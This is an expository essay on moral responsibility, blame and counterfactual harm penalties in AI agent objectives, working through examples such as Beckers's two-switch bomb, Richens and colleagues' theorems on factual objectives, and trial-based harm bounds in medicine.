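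Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their definition of blame. They think President Truman was partly to blame for the deaths from the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that to decide whether he acted wrongly we must also consider what else he could have done. An agent that compares the expected blame of all its options would take those alternatives into account. However, this blame is harder to calculate than outcome-based blame because the agent needs a full causal model, and Chockler and Halpern prove that an efficient general method for computing responsibility in models with many variables is very unlikely to exist.

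In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) define a person as morally responsible for an outcome if her action was a cause of it and a reasonable alternative would have given her a better chance of not being a cause. They measure that chance by counting the plausible ways other people might act under which she would not be a cause. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees (2018) instead require a person to choose a strategy that reduces the probability that her action is a cause.

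Their test for causation, called NESS, comes from legal theory. It counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Suppose three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, when any two of them could have lifted it but one alone could not. No single walker was needed for the rescue, but each was a necessary member of a pair that could have lifted the trunk, so all three are causes of the rescue.

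A case with two snipers shows why Braham and van Hees base responsibility on causing an outcome rather than controlling it. Both snipers shoot the victim, and both are causes of the death. The second sniper was certain to shoot, so the victim would have died whatever the first did, and the first sniper's outcome-based blame is zero. On their account he is still responsible, because he could have lowered his chance of being a cause from 1 to 0 by holding his fire.

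The requirement has limits. A driver who hands his car to an armed carjacker is not responsible for injuries in the bank robbery that follows, because nobody could reasonably ask him to risk his life. If two friends forget to agree on a meeting place, choose between two equally likely ones, and miss each other, nobody is responsible, because neither friend had an option that made this less likely.

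### A bomb with two switches

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) gives an example in which the obvious penalty, the probability that the agent's action causes the bad outcome, fails badly.

Two switches control a bomb through three detonators, and any working detonator sets it off:

- detonator 1 works if switch 1 is on and switch 2 is off
- detonator 2 works if switch 2 is on and switch 1 is off
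- detonator 3 works whenever switch 1 is on

The bomb therefore explodes if at least one switch is on. One assassin controls switch 1 and another controls switch 2. The second assassin reasonably believes that the first will turn on switch 1 with probability 0.6. For each choice he could make about switch 2, there are two possibilities:

| Switch 2 | Switch 1 | Probability | Working detonators | Explosion | Is the choice about switch 2 a cause? |
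|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0.4 | 2 | yes | yes |
| on | on | 0.6 | 3 | yes | no |
| off | off | 0.4 | none | no | no |
| off | on | 0.6 | 1 and 3 | yes | yes |

In the first row, the bomb would not have exploded if switch 2 had been off, so turning it on is a cause. In the second row, only detonator 3 works, and it depends on switch 1 alone. In the last row, detonator 1 works only because switch 2 is off. Detonator 3 would have set off the bomb anyway, so the explosion is overdetermined, and leaving switch 2 off counts as one of the causes.

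If the second assassin turns on switch 2, the probability of an explosion rises from 0.6 to 1, but the probability that he causes one falls from 0.6 to 0.4. If he wants only to avoid being a cause, he should turn the switch on. In Beckers's story he does, the first assassin leaves switch 1 off, and the bomb explodes through detonator 2. The second assassin is clearly responsible, but he satisfies Braham and van Hees's condition because he chose the option with the smaller chance of being a cause. Beckers gets the same 0.4 and 0.6 with the NESS test, Halpern's 2015 definition and a definition of his own.

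The trouble may come from treating a minor contribution as a full cause. Chockler and Halpern's graded measure partly fixes this. In the last row, detonator 3 would have to fail before the explosion depended on switch 2, so k = 1 and leaving the switch off has a responsibility of 1/2. The expected blame is then 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 for leaving it off and 0.4 for turning it on, which ranks the two options correctly.

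Grading responsibility makes the perverse result rarer but does not remove it, because the ranking of the two options depends on the probabilities. Let p be the probability that the first assassin turns on switch 1. Turning on switch 2 has an expected blame of 1 − p, and leaving it off has an expected blame of p/2. When p exceeds two thirds, the graded measure also favours turning it on. At p = 0.9, the expected blame is 0.1 for turning it on and 0.45 for leaving it off, even though turning it on raises the probability of an explosion from 0.9 to 1.

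### Putting the outcome first

Beckers concludes that the probability of the outcome should take priority over the probability of causing it. He still uses causation to decide cases where an agent's options make the outcome equally likely. Suppose each of two snipers is certain that the other will shoot. Neither can change the probability of death, so if blame depended only on that probability, neither would be responsible for the killing, which Beckers finds unacceptable.

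On his definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if its action caused the outcome and it believed that some alternative would have been better in one of two ways:

- the alternative made the outcome less probable
- the alternative made the outcome equally probable, but made the agent less likely to cause it

The second assassin in the bomb example meets the first condition, because leaving the switch off would have lowered the probability of an explosion. The first sniper meets the second condition.

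Beckers also changes the test for causation. Suppose two assassins aim at the same victim, and the first assassin's bullet would arrive first. He decides not to shoot, and the second assassin kills the victim. If we apply the NESS test one step at a time, the first assassin's decision not to shoot counts as a cause of the death, because it kept his bullet from hitting and so left the victim standing when the second bullet arrived. Beckers calls this absurd. His own version, counterfactual NESS, adds that the agent must have had another option that would not have caused the outcome by the same route or part of it. Shooting would have caused the death by part of that route, so not shooting no longer counts as a cause.

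Halpern's 2015 definition handles that case correctly as well, but Beckers objects to it with another example, in which one man loads a gun for a second man, who does not fire. A third man then shoots the prisoner, only because the second man did not. Loading the unused gun is part of a cause of the prisoner's death under Halpern's definition, but not under counterfactual NESS. Similarly, if an AI agent supplied a tool that nobody used, a causation-based penalty that relied on Halpern's definition could include outcomes to which the tool contributed nothing.

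To measure responsibility by degree, Beckers first finds the best available action, a*. Among the actions that make the outcome least probable, this is the one least likely to cause it. If C(a) is the probability that action a would cause the outcome, then

degree(a) = P(bad | do a) − P(bad | do a*) + α × max{0, C(a) − C(a*)}

where α sets the importance of causation. The difference between the first two terms is outcome-based blame without the discount for cost. After the event, the degree is zero if the agent turns out not to be responsible, for instance because its action was not a cause.

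In the bomb example, a* is leaving switch 2 off. Turning it on has a degree of

(1 − 0.6) + α × max{0, 0.4 − 0.6} = 0.4

The causation term drops out because turning on the switch makes the second assassin less likely to be a cause. Leaving the switch off has a degree of responsibility of 0. For the first sniper, the outcome terms cancel and the causation term is α × (1 − 0), so his degree of responsibility is α.

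Beckers intends the definition for AI systems as well as for judging them. He suggests that one natural way to use it is to require a system to try to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes. He treats responsibility as weaker than blame, since a full account of blame would also consider how bad the outcome was and what the agent would have had to sacrifice. A designer can supply both through the choice of outcome and the task reward. Beckers does not write out an objective, but his suggestion leads naturally to

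expected task reward − β × degree(a)

where β is again the blame weight. With this objective, an agent in the second assassin's position turns on the switch only if it gains more than 0.4β in reward by doing so.

The designer must choose whether the penalty should account for luck. After the agent turns on switch 2, there is still a 0.6 probability that the first assassin's switch is also on, in which case the agent has not caused the explosion and is not responsible. Accounting for this lowers the expected degree of responsibility from 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The agent still prefers to leave the switch off, but a much smaller reward would be enough to make it turn the switch on. The larger figure seems the better penalty, because the agent makes the explosion certain whether or not the first assassin's switch is on.

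A more serious problem is that the weighted sum does not keep the strict priority in Beckers's definition. Consider a disease that kills 50 of every hundred patients. Drug X relieves the symptoms but kills 10 patients who would otherwise have lived, so 60 die in all. Drug Y relieves the symptoms equally well and kills 55 patients: 5 who would have lived, and the 50 whom the disease would have killed a little later. The best action for avoiding deaths is to give neither drug. Compared with that, and with α = 1, the degrees of responsibility for a patient's death are

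- drug X: 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20
- drug Y: 0.05 + 0.55 = 0.60

If relieving the symptoms earns enough reward to justify giving a drug, the agent chooses drug X, even though five more patients in a hundred die. The outcome's probability is guaranteed to take priority over causation only for a*, which always has a degree of zero. Between two worse options, the agent can reject the one that makes the outcome less likely because that option is more likely to cause it. In this example, the agent chooses drug Y only if α is below 1/9. A designer who wants causation only to break ties would have to compare the probabilities of the outcome first and consider causation only when they are equal.

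### The bomb under a harm penalty

Harm aversion gives a sensible answer to the bomb example without a test for actual causation. Suppose the people nearby have a total utility of 1 if the bomb does not explode and 0 if it does, and the default action is to leave switch 2 off. Turning switch 2 on makes them worse off only if switch 1 is off, so the expected harm is 0.4. The expected harm of leaving it off is 0.

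The harm equals the outcome-based blame here because turning on the switch never prevents an explosion. No benefit offsets the harm, so the whole rise in probability from 0.6 to 1 comes from cases in which someone is worse off. If the designer had made turning on the switch the default, neither option would do any harm, and only the ordinary utility in the objective would favour leaving it off.

A simpler notion of responsibility gives the same figures. In *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, an agent is passively responsible for an outcome if it occurs and the agent could have prevented it while everyone else acted as they did. The second assassin's probability of being responsible in this sense is 0.4 if he turns on his switch and 0 if he doesn't. Parker, Grandi and Lorini connect passive responsibility to regret, meaning how much better the agent could have done given what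 the others did. They show that an agent can reliably minimise its expected responsibility by choosing a regret-minimising strategy that is not dominated, meaning that no other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.

None of these measures gives the first sniper a reason not to shoot. The second sniper will kill the victim anyway, so the first sniper's shot does no harm compared with not shooting and does not raise the probability of death, and he bears no passive responsibility. Only a penalty that counts causes, such as Chockler and Halpern's blame or the tie-breaking term in Beckers's formula, would stop him.

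## Which objectives cannot avoid harm reliably

Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it is the expected value of some function J(a, x, y) of the action, the context and the actual outcome. Most objectives in machine learning are factual, including expected utility and reward models trained on people's ratings of what an agent did. Harm-penalised utility is not, because it also depends on what would have happened in the same case under the default action.

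Richens and colleagues prove that factual objectives cannot avoid harm reliably, whatever function the designer chooses for J. Their argument also applies to outcome-based blame and, less obviously, to the simplest kind of causation-based blame.

### The theorems

In the theorems, an action is strictly harmful if some other available action would give the person at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available, because it has the same survival rate but causes more harm. An objective is strictly harmful if an agent could maximise it by taking a strictly harmful action. An objective that ranks the two treatments equally is therefore strictly harmful, since an agent maximising it might choose treatment 2.

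Harm-penalised utility meets this standard in every environment, for any utility function, any default action and any harm weight λ above zero (Theorem 2). If another action gave at least as much utility with less harm, its utility minus λ times its harm would be higher, so the agent would have chosen it instead.

Theorems 3 and 4 concern outcome distributional shifts, which are changes in how actions lead to outcomes, such as those caused by a new strain of a disease. Formally, such a shift alters the structural equation for the outcome or the probabilities of the background variables in that equation. The agent may retrain indefinitely in the new environment, but the objective J stays the same.

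Both theorems also require the person's utility to be outcome dependent, meaning that for every pair of actions in question, the best outcome of each is better for her than the worst outcome of the other. This condition fails for a patient who would rather die with treatment 1 than survive without it. One action would then be better for her whatever happened, so information about outcomes would not help the agent choose between them.

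- Theorem 3: if utility is outcome dependent for the default action and one other action, some shift makes expected utility a strictly harmful objective.
- Theorem 4: if utility is outcome dependent for the default action and two other actions, then for every factual objective there is some shift that makes it strictly harmful.

### The proof of Theorem 4

Suppose a designer knows that treatment 2 harms some patients, and so makes J deduct more for a death after treatment 2 than after treatment 1. The agent now correctly prefers treatment 1. Richens and colleagues consider this approach and a similar one, in which a health assistant learns from clinicians who penalise harmful treatments. The proof shows that neither approach can work after every shift, and the two treatments illustrate this.

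The proof starts with two actions that have equal expected utility, as the treatments do. Outcome dependence ensures that such cases exist because the actions' ranges of utility overlap, so we can choose probabilities for each action's best and worst outcomes that make the expected utilities equal.

Next, suppose that a patient's outcomes under different actions are independent. Half of untreated patients live and a fifth of treated patients die, so each treatment has an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. In other examples, the two actions might differ in expected harm. The proof then sets the default action's expected utility equal to theirs and replaces the more harmful action with a lottery between it and the default, which lowers the expected harm without changing the expected utility.

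The third step changes who dies with treatment 1, but not how many. The table shows three possible populations of 100 patients.

| Untreated | With treatment 1 | Population A | Independent outcomes | Population B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lives | lives | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| lives | dies | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| dies | lives | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| dies | dies | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Population A is the one in the original example. In all three populations, 50 patients die untreated and 20 die with treatment 1. The second row gives the harm of treatment 1, which is 0 in population A and 0.2 in population B. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients and has a harm of 0.1 in every population.

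The score a factual objective gives an action depends only on how often each outcome follows that action, so each treatment gets the same score in population A as in population B. To avoid strict harm in both populations, the objective would have to score treatment 1 above treatment 2 in A and below it in B. No factual objective can do this, so every factual objective is strictly harmful in at least one of the two populations.

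The designer's J fails to avoid harm in population B. The agent still chooses treatment 1, but out of every 100 patients, the treatment now kills 20 who would have lived without it. Retraining does not help, because trials in the two populations would produce the same data.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems prove that a bad shift exists, but not that it is likely. The shift to population B is strange. Treatment 1 used to have no effect on the patients it failed to cure, but now it cures everyone whom the disease would have killed and kills two fifths of those who would have recovered without treatment. A real change in a drug's effects would usually change the death rates too, and an agent with a factual objective would respond to that.

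Theorem 3 is also weaker than it sounds. An agent that maximises expected utility never chooses an action when another has higher expected utility, so it can be strictly harmful only when two actions tie exactly. It can therefore avoid being strictly harmful and still do a great deal of harm for a trivial gain. If treatment 2 saved one more patient in a million than treatment 1, choosing it would no longer count as strictly harmful, although the treatment would still kill ten patients in a hundred who would have lived untreated.

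A penalty written into J can fail by a wider margin. Suppose treatment 2 improves in population B, so that only 19 in 100 patients die with it. It is now better than treatment 1 for both survival and harm. But if J counts each death after treatment 2 twice, the agent compares 38 with 20 and still chooses treatment 1. Without the penalty, it would choose treatment 2.

Theorem 4 has an exception that is not obvious from its wording. An objective that rewards the agent only for taking the default action is factual, but it is safe under every shift, because the default does no harm compared with itself and so can never be strictly harmful. The proof excludes this objective by restricting the agent to a choice between two other actions. The theorem therefore applies to agents that must sometimes choose between actions other than the default, which includes almost any useful agent.

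A more serious limitation is that Theorem 2 assumes the agent has the correct causal model of each environment. Trials cannot distinguish population A from population B, so an agent with only trial data could not compute its harm penalty in either. Even with the right objective, the agent would need some other source of causal knowledge, such as an understanding of what the drug does in the body.

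Richens and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that people reason about counterfactuals without perfect causal models, and that deep learning systems have begun to make useful counterfactual predictions in areas such as medical imaging. Counterfactuals are easier to work out in simulations, because a programmer can rerun a situation with the same random factors and a different action.

### Whether blame penalties escape the proof

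Richens and colleagues do not apply their theorem to blame, but the proof extends to it. The proof does not require the objective to be an expected value. It works for any objective that ranks the two treatments the same way in populations A and B, including every objective that we can calculate from interventional probabilities. Risk aversion is one example, because the variance of an outcome is the same in both populations, although it is not the expected value of any fixed function J.

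Outcome-based blame also cannot avoid harm reliably, with or without the discount for cost. If the designated outcome is the patient's death, both treatments have zero blame in both populations, because no option brings the probability of death below 0.2. The task reward might favour one treatment, but it would favour the same one in both populations.

A penalty for causation-based blame does not ensure a correct ranking of the actions, though it looks more promising. It can differ between populations with the same death rates, because whether a treatment caused a death depends on what would otherwise have happened to the same patient.

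In the simplest test, a treatment causes a death if some alternative would have saved the patient. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a definition of actual cause that allows comparison with any alternative action. That definition reduces to the simplest test when the model's only non-background variables are the treatment and whether the patient dies.

In the table of eight kinds of patient, 20 in 100 patients die with each treatment. Another option would have saved 16 of them, and the other 4 would die whatever the doctor did. Each treatment therefore has a 0.16 probability of causing a death, so an agent with this penalty is indifferent between the treatments.

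The two figures had to be equal. A patient who lives with action a is always one whom at least one option would save, so

P(a causes death) = P(at least one option would save the patient) − P(patient lives with a)

This penalty is 0.96 − 0.80 = 0.16 for both treatments. The first term is the same for every action, so the penalty ranks actions by their death rates alone, as outcome-based blame does. We need counterfactual probabilities to calculate the size of the penalty, but not to rank actions by it. The passive responsibility that Parker, Grandi and Lorini connect to regret has the same property.

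Koch and Imai prove a general version of this result in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*. Experiments can determine how an objective ranks every pair of policies if and only if the objective is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome of only one action. The sum may also include a term that combines the outcomes in any way, as long as that term doesn't depend on which action the agent takes. The probability that at least one option would save the patient comes from such a term. Any additive objective ranks the treatments the same way in populations A and B, so the proof of Theorem 4 applies to it too.

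The result changes if we compare each treatment only with no treatment. Treatment 1 then causes a death with probability 0 and treatment 2 with probability 0.1, so the agent prefers treatment 1. These probabilities equal the expected harm of each treatment.

| Penalty | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the death rate over the best option | 0 | 0 |
| Increase in the death rate over no treatment | 0 | 0 |
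| Probability that the patient dies and another option would have saved her | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Probability that the patient dies and would have lived untreated | 0 | 0.10 |

The fixed default explains the difference between the last two rows. Without it, a death after treatment 1 counts against the agent whenever treatment 2 would have saved the patient, and these deaths exactly balance the ones that count against treatment 2. The penalty must also compare each patient's outcome with and without treatment, because an agent that compares only overall death rates finds that neither treatment increases deaths relative to no treatment.

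Definitions of causation that allow for preemption can distinguish the treatments without a fixed default. For example, an agent using the figures of 16% and 20% from Beckers and colleagues would prefer treatment 1. The proof of Theorem 4 does not apply to a penalty based on such a definition, but the penalty can still make an agent strictly harmful.

Suppose an agent must give either drug X or drug Y from the previous section. Drug Y has a higher survival rate and does less counterfactual harm, but it causes 55 deaths per hundred patients, while drug X causes 10. If the agent maximises the probability of survival minus β times the probability of causing a death, drug X scores 0.40 − 0.10β and drug Y scores 0.45 − 0.55β. The agent therefore chooses drug X whenever β is above 1/9, even though drug X is worse for both survival and harm.

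### When the causal model is unknown

A designer without a reliable causal model can still limit the harm an agent does, by using the upper bound that Richens and colleagues suggest. A patient whom a treatment kills, but who would have lived untreated, belongs to two groups: those who would live untreated and those who die with the treatment. The share of such patients cannot exceed the smaller group, so

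expected harm ≤ min{P(lives | do no treatment), P(dies | do treatment)}

Trials can estimate both of these probabilities. If an agent departs from the default only when an action raises expected utility by at least λ times this bound, then any action it takes has an expected benefit of at least (1 + λ) times its expected harm, whichever causal model is correct.

This is consistent with Theorem 4, because the bound depends only on interventional probabilities, and an agent that uses it can still choose the more harmful of two equally effective actions. For treatment 1, the bound of 0.2 is correct in population B and far too high in population A. The bound limits how much harm the agent will accept for a given benefit, but the agent may still cause needless harm within that limit.

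More information about each patient can tighten the bound. Suppose a test divides patients into two equal groups before treatment, one in which 90% are robust to the disease and one in which 10% are. In the mostly robust group, 4% die with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 2. These death rates are the bounds because both are below the 90% who would live untreated. In the other group only 10% would live untreated, so the bound is 0.1 for both treatments. Averaging over the groups gives 0.07 for treatment 1 and 0.15 for treatment 2. The true figures are 0 and 0.1, but the agent can now rank the treatments correctly. A perfect test for robustness would give the true figures.

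Sawant and Stensrud accept that such information can help when the only outcomes are life and death, but expect less from it when outcomes are more varied. In their tuberculosis example, the trial data show that between a third and a half of patients do worse with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and all the others do better. If a clinic gives each patient who does worse between one and two times the weight of each who does better, it cannot tell from the data whether to prescribe the antibiotics. Koch and colleagues also warn that basing decisions on bounds can lead to overly cautious choices or no recommendation, especially when there are many options.

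Sometimes a designer knows enough not to need bounds. Koch and Imai consider the case where there are only two outcomes and the designer can order the actions so that nobody does worse with a later action than with an earlier one. Every counterfactual objective is then additive, so experiments can determine how it ranks policies, even if it contains a harm penalty. In the original example, no treatment and treatment 1 meet this condition, but treatment 2 does not, because it kills some patients who would have lived untreated and saves others who would have died.

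Gelman and Mikhaeil, who devised the Russian roulette example, propose to avoid the problem by averaging first. Their agent calculates the probability of survival with each gun and compares the two probabilities, so it does not need data on which players would have survived which gun. With their formula, the agent picks the safer gun.

Koch and colleagues show that this result depends on how we write the formula. Two versions agree whenever each outcome is simply life or death, but they give opposite recommendations once we put in probabilities, and one recommends the more dangerous gun. The proof of Theorem 4 also applies to the proposal, since the survival probabilities are the same in populations A and B.

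*Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) derives the tightest possible bounds on the share of people whom an action harms directly, the share it harms through an intermediate variable, and the total share it harms. A designer who wants to exclude harm that passes through another agent's behaviour could use such bounds when the exact shares are unknown.

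## How the two penalties rank actions when the agent acts alone

Even when an agent knows the causal model and nobody else's choices affect the result, harm aversion and blame aversion can lead to different actions. Outcome-based blame offsets the deaths an action causes with the deaths it prevents, while a harm penalty does not. Blame also covers only the outcome the designer specified, while harm covers every loss of utility in proportion to its size.

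### Deaths caused and deaths prevented

Let the designated outcome be a patient's death and the default be no treatment. For any treatment a, the equation linking harm and benefit becomes

P(death | do a) − P(death | do nothing) = expected harm − expected benefit

Outcome-based blame rises and falls with the whole difference, but the harm penalty depends on the harm alone.

Suppose treatment 1 has run out, so the agent must give treatment 2 or nothing. A harm-averse agent withholds treatment 2 once λ exceeds 3, and 50 of every 100 patients then die instead of 20. Withholding carries an outcome-based blame of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, while treating carries none, so a blame-averse agent gives the treatment whatever its blame weight β.

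The threshold of 3 is the gain in survival divided by the expected harm, 0.3/0.1. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) defines the largest harm aversion that still justifies treatment using a similar ratio, but divides by the highest harm consistent with the data. This is why the threshold was only 1.5 for an agent that relied on that upper bound for treatment 2.

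A large harm weight can rule out an action that would save far more people than it kills. Richens and colleagues used a weight of 100 for their antipsychotic drug. An agent with that weight would withhold treatment 2 even if only 1% of patients were allergic to it, although mortality would be 1% with the treatment and 50% without it. The agent would withhold it because the treatment would save 99 patients for each one it killed, and the agent requires 101.

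Harm aversion can also favour the less effective of two treatments. Suppose treatment 1 is available again and a new version of treatment 2 halves the allergy rate to 10%.

| Option | Saved per 100 | Killed per 100 | Total deaths per 100 | Outcome-based blame | Harm-penalised utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Treatment 1 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| New treatment 2 | 45 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.9 − 0.05λ |

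A blame-averse agent chooses the new treatment 2. A harm-averse agent chooses treatment 1 once λ exceeds 2, although twice as many patients die with treatment 1. Choosing treatment 1 avoids killing five patients who would have lived without treatment, but fifteen more die among those who would have died of the disease without treatment.

A penalty for causing deaths need not have this effect. If the choice is between the original treatment 2 and nothing, the treatment causes 20 deaths per hundred patients, including 10 patients the disease would have killed anyway. Withholding it causes at least 40, because 40 of the patients who die untreated would have lived with it. An agent that minimises the deaths it causes therefore gives the treatment. The harm-averse agent withholds it because it measures harm from a fixed default, and the default itself never counts as harmful.

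### Losses outside the designated outcome

An invented example shows what can go wrong when the designated outcome is too narrow. An agent manages a reservoir above a town, and its task reward is the electricity the dam generates in a year. If it keeps the water at the normal level, which is the default, it earns 10 and the town floods with probability 0.02. If it empties the reservoir in spring, it earns 8 and the town cannot flood, but farmers lose their harvest for lack of water. The townspeople would lose 100 units of utility in total from a flood, which would not reach the farms, and the farmers would lose 50 from a failed harvest.

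Suppose the designated outcome is a flood in the town. The blame-averse agent scores 10 − 0.02β for keeping the normal level and 8 for emptying the reservoir, so it empties the reservoir once β exceeds 100. The farmers are then certain to lose 50, while the town is spared an expected loss of 2. A harm-averse agent with the same task reward scores 10 for keeping the normal level and 8 − 50λ for emptying the reservoir, so it keeps the normal level at every λ.

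Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner intend blame to be narrow in this way. On their definition, a better alternative changes the blame for an outcome only if it is better in a way that affects that outcome. This suits a court asking who should answer for a particular flood, but an agent must also consider all the other effects of its action.

The designer can repair the objective by penalising the lost harvest separately, just as each death is penalised separately in the trolley problem. If the list of penalties covers every possible loss and each weight equals the size of the loss, the agent maximises people's expected utility along with its electricity. A longer list removes the problem of scope, but benefits still offset harms.

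A harm penalty can fail in the same example if the flood becomes more likely. Suppose that after a wet winter, the town will flood with probability 0.7 at the normal water level. The expected loss from a flood is now 70, more than the value of the harvest. The blame-averse agent empties the reservoir if β is above about 2.9. The harm-averse agent still does nothing, because its reward covers only electricity, so it gains nothing by saving the town. If the designer adds everyone's utility to the reward, the normal level scores 10 − 70 = −60 and emptying the reservoir scores 8 − 50 − 50λ. The agent then empties the reservoir only if λ is below 0.36.

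Harm also differs from blame in that it depends on how much people lose. In their tuberculosis example, Sawant and Stensrud try out a utility scale with death at 0, extensively drug-resistant disease at 3, multiple-drug-resistant disease at 4, latent infection at 5, a cure with side effects at 9 and a cure without them at 10. If each patient's outcomes under the different options are independent, weak antibiotics leave 69% of patients worse off than no treatment, by 1 unit each. Strong antibiotics leave only 42% worse off, but by 2 units each. The expected harm is 0.69 for weak antibiotics and 0.83 for strong ones.

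If the designated outcome is drug-resistant disease of either kind, the order reverses, because five sixths of patients develop it with weak antibiotics and half with strong ones. Sawant and Stensrud object that counterfactual harm ignores the size of a loss. Their objection applies to a penalty on the number of people harmed, and to a broad designated outcome like this one, but not to Richens and colleagues' formula.

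The formula's results depend on the utilities, which people may disagree about. On the scale above, strong antibiotics have the highest expected utility, at 6, and no treatment has the lowest, at about 4.2. Sawant and Stensrud give a second scale that ranks the six outcomes in the same order but spaces them differently. On that scale, no treatment has the highest expected utility, at about 6.7, and strong antibiotics have the lowest, at 5.

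### The case for accepting worse average results

A designer who sets λ above zero is prepared to see more people die on average so that the agent kills fewer people who would otherwise have lived. An argument for this needs four premises:

1. For each person, there is a fact about what would have happened under the default action.
2. Killing someone who would have lived is worse than failing to save someone who would have died.
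3. The difference is large enough to justify some loss of life overall, and does not merely settle ties.
4. The agent should act on this difference even if the people affected, judging by their own chances, would choose the option with the higher survival rate.

If all four are true, the agent should sometimes choose an option with a lower survival rate.

Richens and colleagues support the claim that killing is worse by pointing out that the disease causes the deaths under treatment 1, while the doctor causes those under treatment 2, and that this difference matters ethically. However, their comparison of the two treatments does little to support the third premise. Both treatments have a survival rate of 80%, so a rule that considered harm only to break ties would also choose treatment 1, and it would never choose a treatment with a lower survival rate.

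The tie-breaking rule violates continuity, one of the axioms that Koch and colleagues extend to preferences about counterfactual outcomes. If treatment 1 is better than treatment 2, and treatment 2 is better than certain death, continuity requires that treatment 1 remain better than treatment 2 when some small risk of death is added to it. Under the rule, any added risk makes treatment 1 worse, because it brings survival below 80%. An agent that satisfies the axioms and prefers treatment 1 must therefore be willing to accept a slightly lower chance of survival to avoid harm. But the reduction can be arbitrarily small, so this argument cannot justify a harm weight of 2 or 3.

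The example of a hospital that could kill a passer-by to save five patients gives better support for harm aversion. If it would be wrong to kill him, avoiding harm is worth a net loss of at least four lives. But the passer-by has nothing to gain from the operation, whereas treatment 2 could save each patient who might receive it.

This difference matters for the fourth premise. Before learning whether she is allergic or robust, each of the hundred patients has a 50% chance of dying without treatment and a 20% chance of dying with treatment 2. If they want to live, they will all choose treatment 2. An agent with a harm weight above 3 refuses to give it to any of them, supposedly to avoid harming them. Every patient would also choose the new treatment 2 over treatment 1, since it halves her risk of death.

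Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, make this objection with their two guns, where a harm-averse player may keep the more dangerous one. They contrast the guns with a medical case that has the same probabilities, in which a snakebite is fatal without an antidote. The current antidote fails in the one sixth of people with a certain genetic condition, and a new one fails in the one seventh with a different, unrelated condition. Nobody can test for either condition. Gelman and Mikhaeil's method averages over luck but not over genes, so it chooses the safer gun but can recommend the older antidote.

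It is hard to see why a patient should accept this. If she does not know her genes, her risk is one in six with the old antidote and one in seven with the new one, exactly as with the guns. Another example from Gelman and Mikhaeil suggests that a fixed trait is not enough. A company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, but could choose to lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7 instead. The numbers are fixed, but the company can learn nothing relevant about its customers from them, and Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to treat the losses as random. A gene that nobody can detect is much the same from the patient's point of view.

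One reply is that patients may care about more than survival. Someone who would much rather die of her disease than of a drug might choose treatment 1 even at a higher risk of death, and an agent acting for her should respect that. But then the patient should set the harm weight, and an agent should not impose one on patients who want the best chance of living. Gelman and Mikhaeil mention people's control over their own lives as a possible reason to keep the existing treatment, but this is also a reason to let the patient choose.

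They also suggest that a "do no harm" principle could have enough social value to be worth some objectively bad decisions, just as a society enforces unjust rulings to preserve the rule of law. This might justify a simple rule for doctors who are tempted to intervene too much. To justify a harm weight for an AI agent, one would have to show that it errs in a similar way.

The objection does not apply when people already know they would lose. The farmers below the reservoir would not agree to have it emptied, and the passer-by would not agree to be killed. A designer can protect such people without denying anyone treatment 2. The agent would use everything it knows about each person to estimate her expected utility, and incur a penalty only if that is lower under the action than under the default. Emptying the reservoir would still be penalized, but treatment 2 would not, because it raises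 every patient's chance of survival from 50% to 80%.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, call this kind of loss interventionist harm. It is the test they favour, so it too fails to distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2. Penalising it also violates the axiom of independence, which requires a preference between two prospects to stay the same when we mix each of them with the same third prospect. Koch and colleagues show how badly a related rule can violate the axiom. That rule gives no credit to a new option unless it offers a better chance of survival than the old one. If the old option offers a better than 40% chance, a new option with a 40% chance scores no higher than certain death. Including ordinary utility in the objective avoids that result, but not every violation of the axiom.

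### The dispute in medicine

The dispute over precision medicine is about the same question. In *Personalized Decision Making* (2022), Mueller and Pearl propose combining trial data with records of patients' own choices in order to learn how individuals would respond to a treatment. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, reject the approach and analyse its main example in detail.

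In a drug trial, 49% of treated patients and 21% of untreated patients recover, and these rates are the same for women and men. Outside the trial, patients choose whether to take the drug, and 70% of each sex do.

| Per 100 patients | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Take the drug and recover | 19 | 49 |
| Take the drug and do not recover | 51 | 21 |
| Decline the drug and recover | 21 | 21 |
| Decline the drug and do not recover | 9 | 9 |

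Assuming the patients in the trial are similar to those outside it, the trial shows that 49 in every hundred men would recover if they all took the drug, and 21 would recover if none did. Outside the trial, where men choose for themselves, 49 in every hundred take the drug and recover, so none of the men who decline it would have recovered with it. Another 21 decline the drug and recover, so none of the men who take it would have recovered without it. The drug therefore helps the 49 who take it and recover, and it would harm the 21 who decline it and recover.

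The same reasoning shows that the drug harms no women. Of every hundred women, 51 take the drug and do not recover. The trial predicts that 51 would fail to recover if all hundred took it, so every woman who declines it would have recovered with it. The drug would help 28 women in a hundred, 19 who take it and 9 who decline it. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a doctor should consider harm as well as average benefit, because a trial alone would make the drug look equally good for both sexes.

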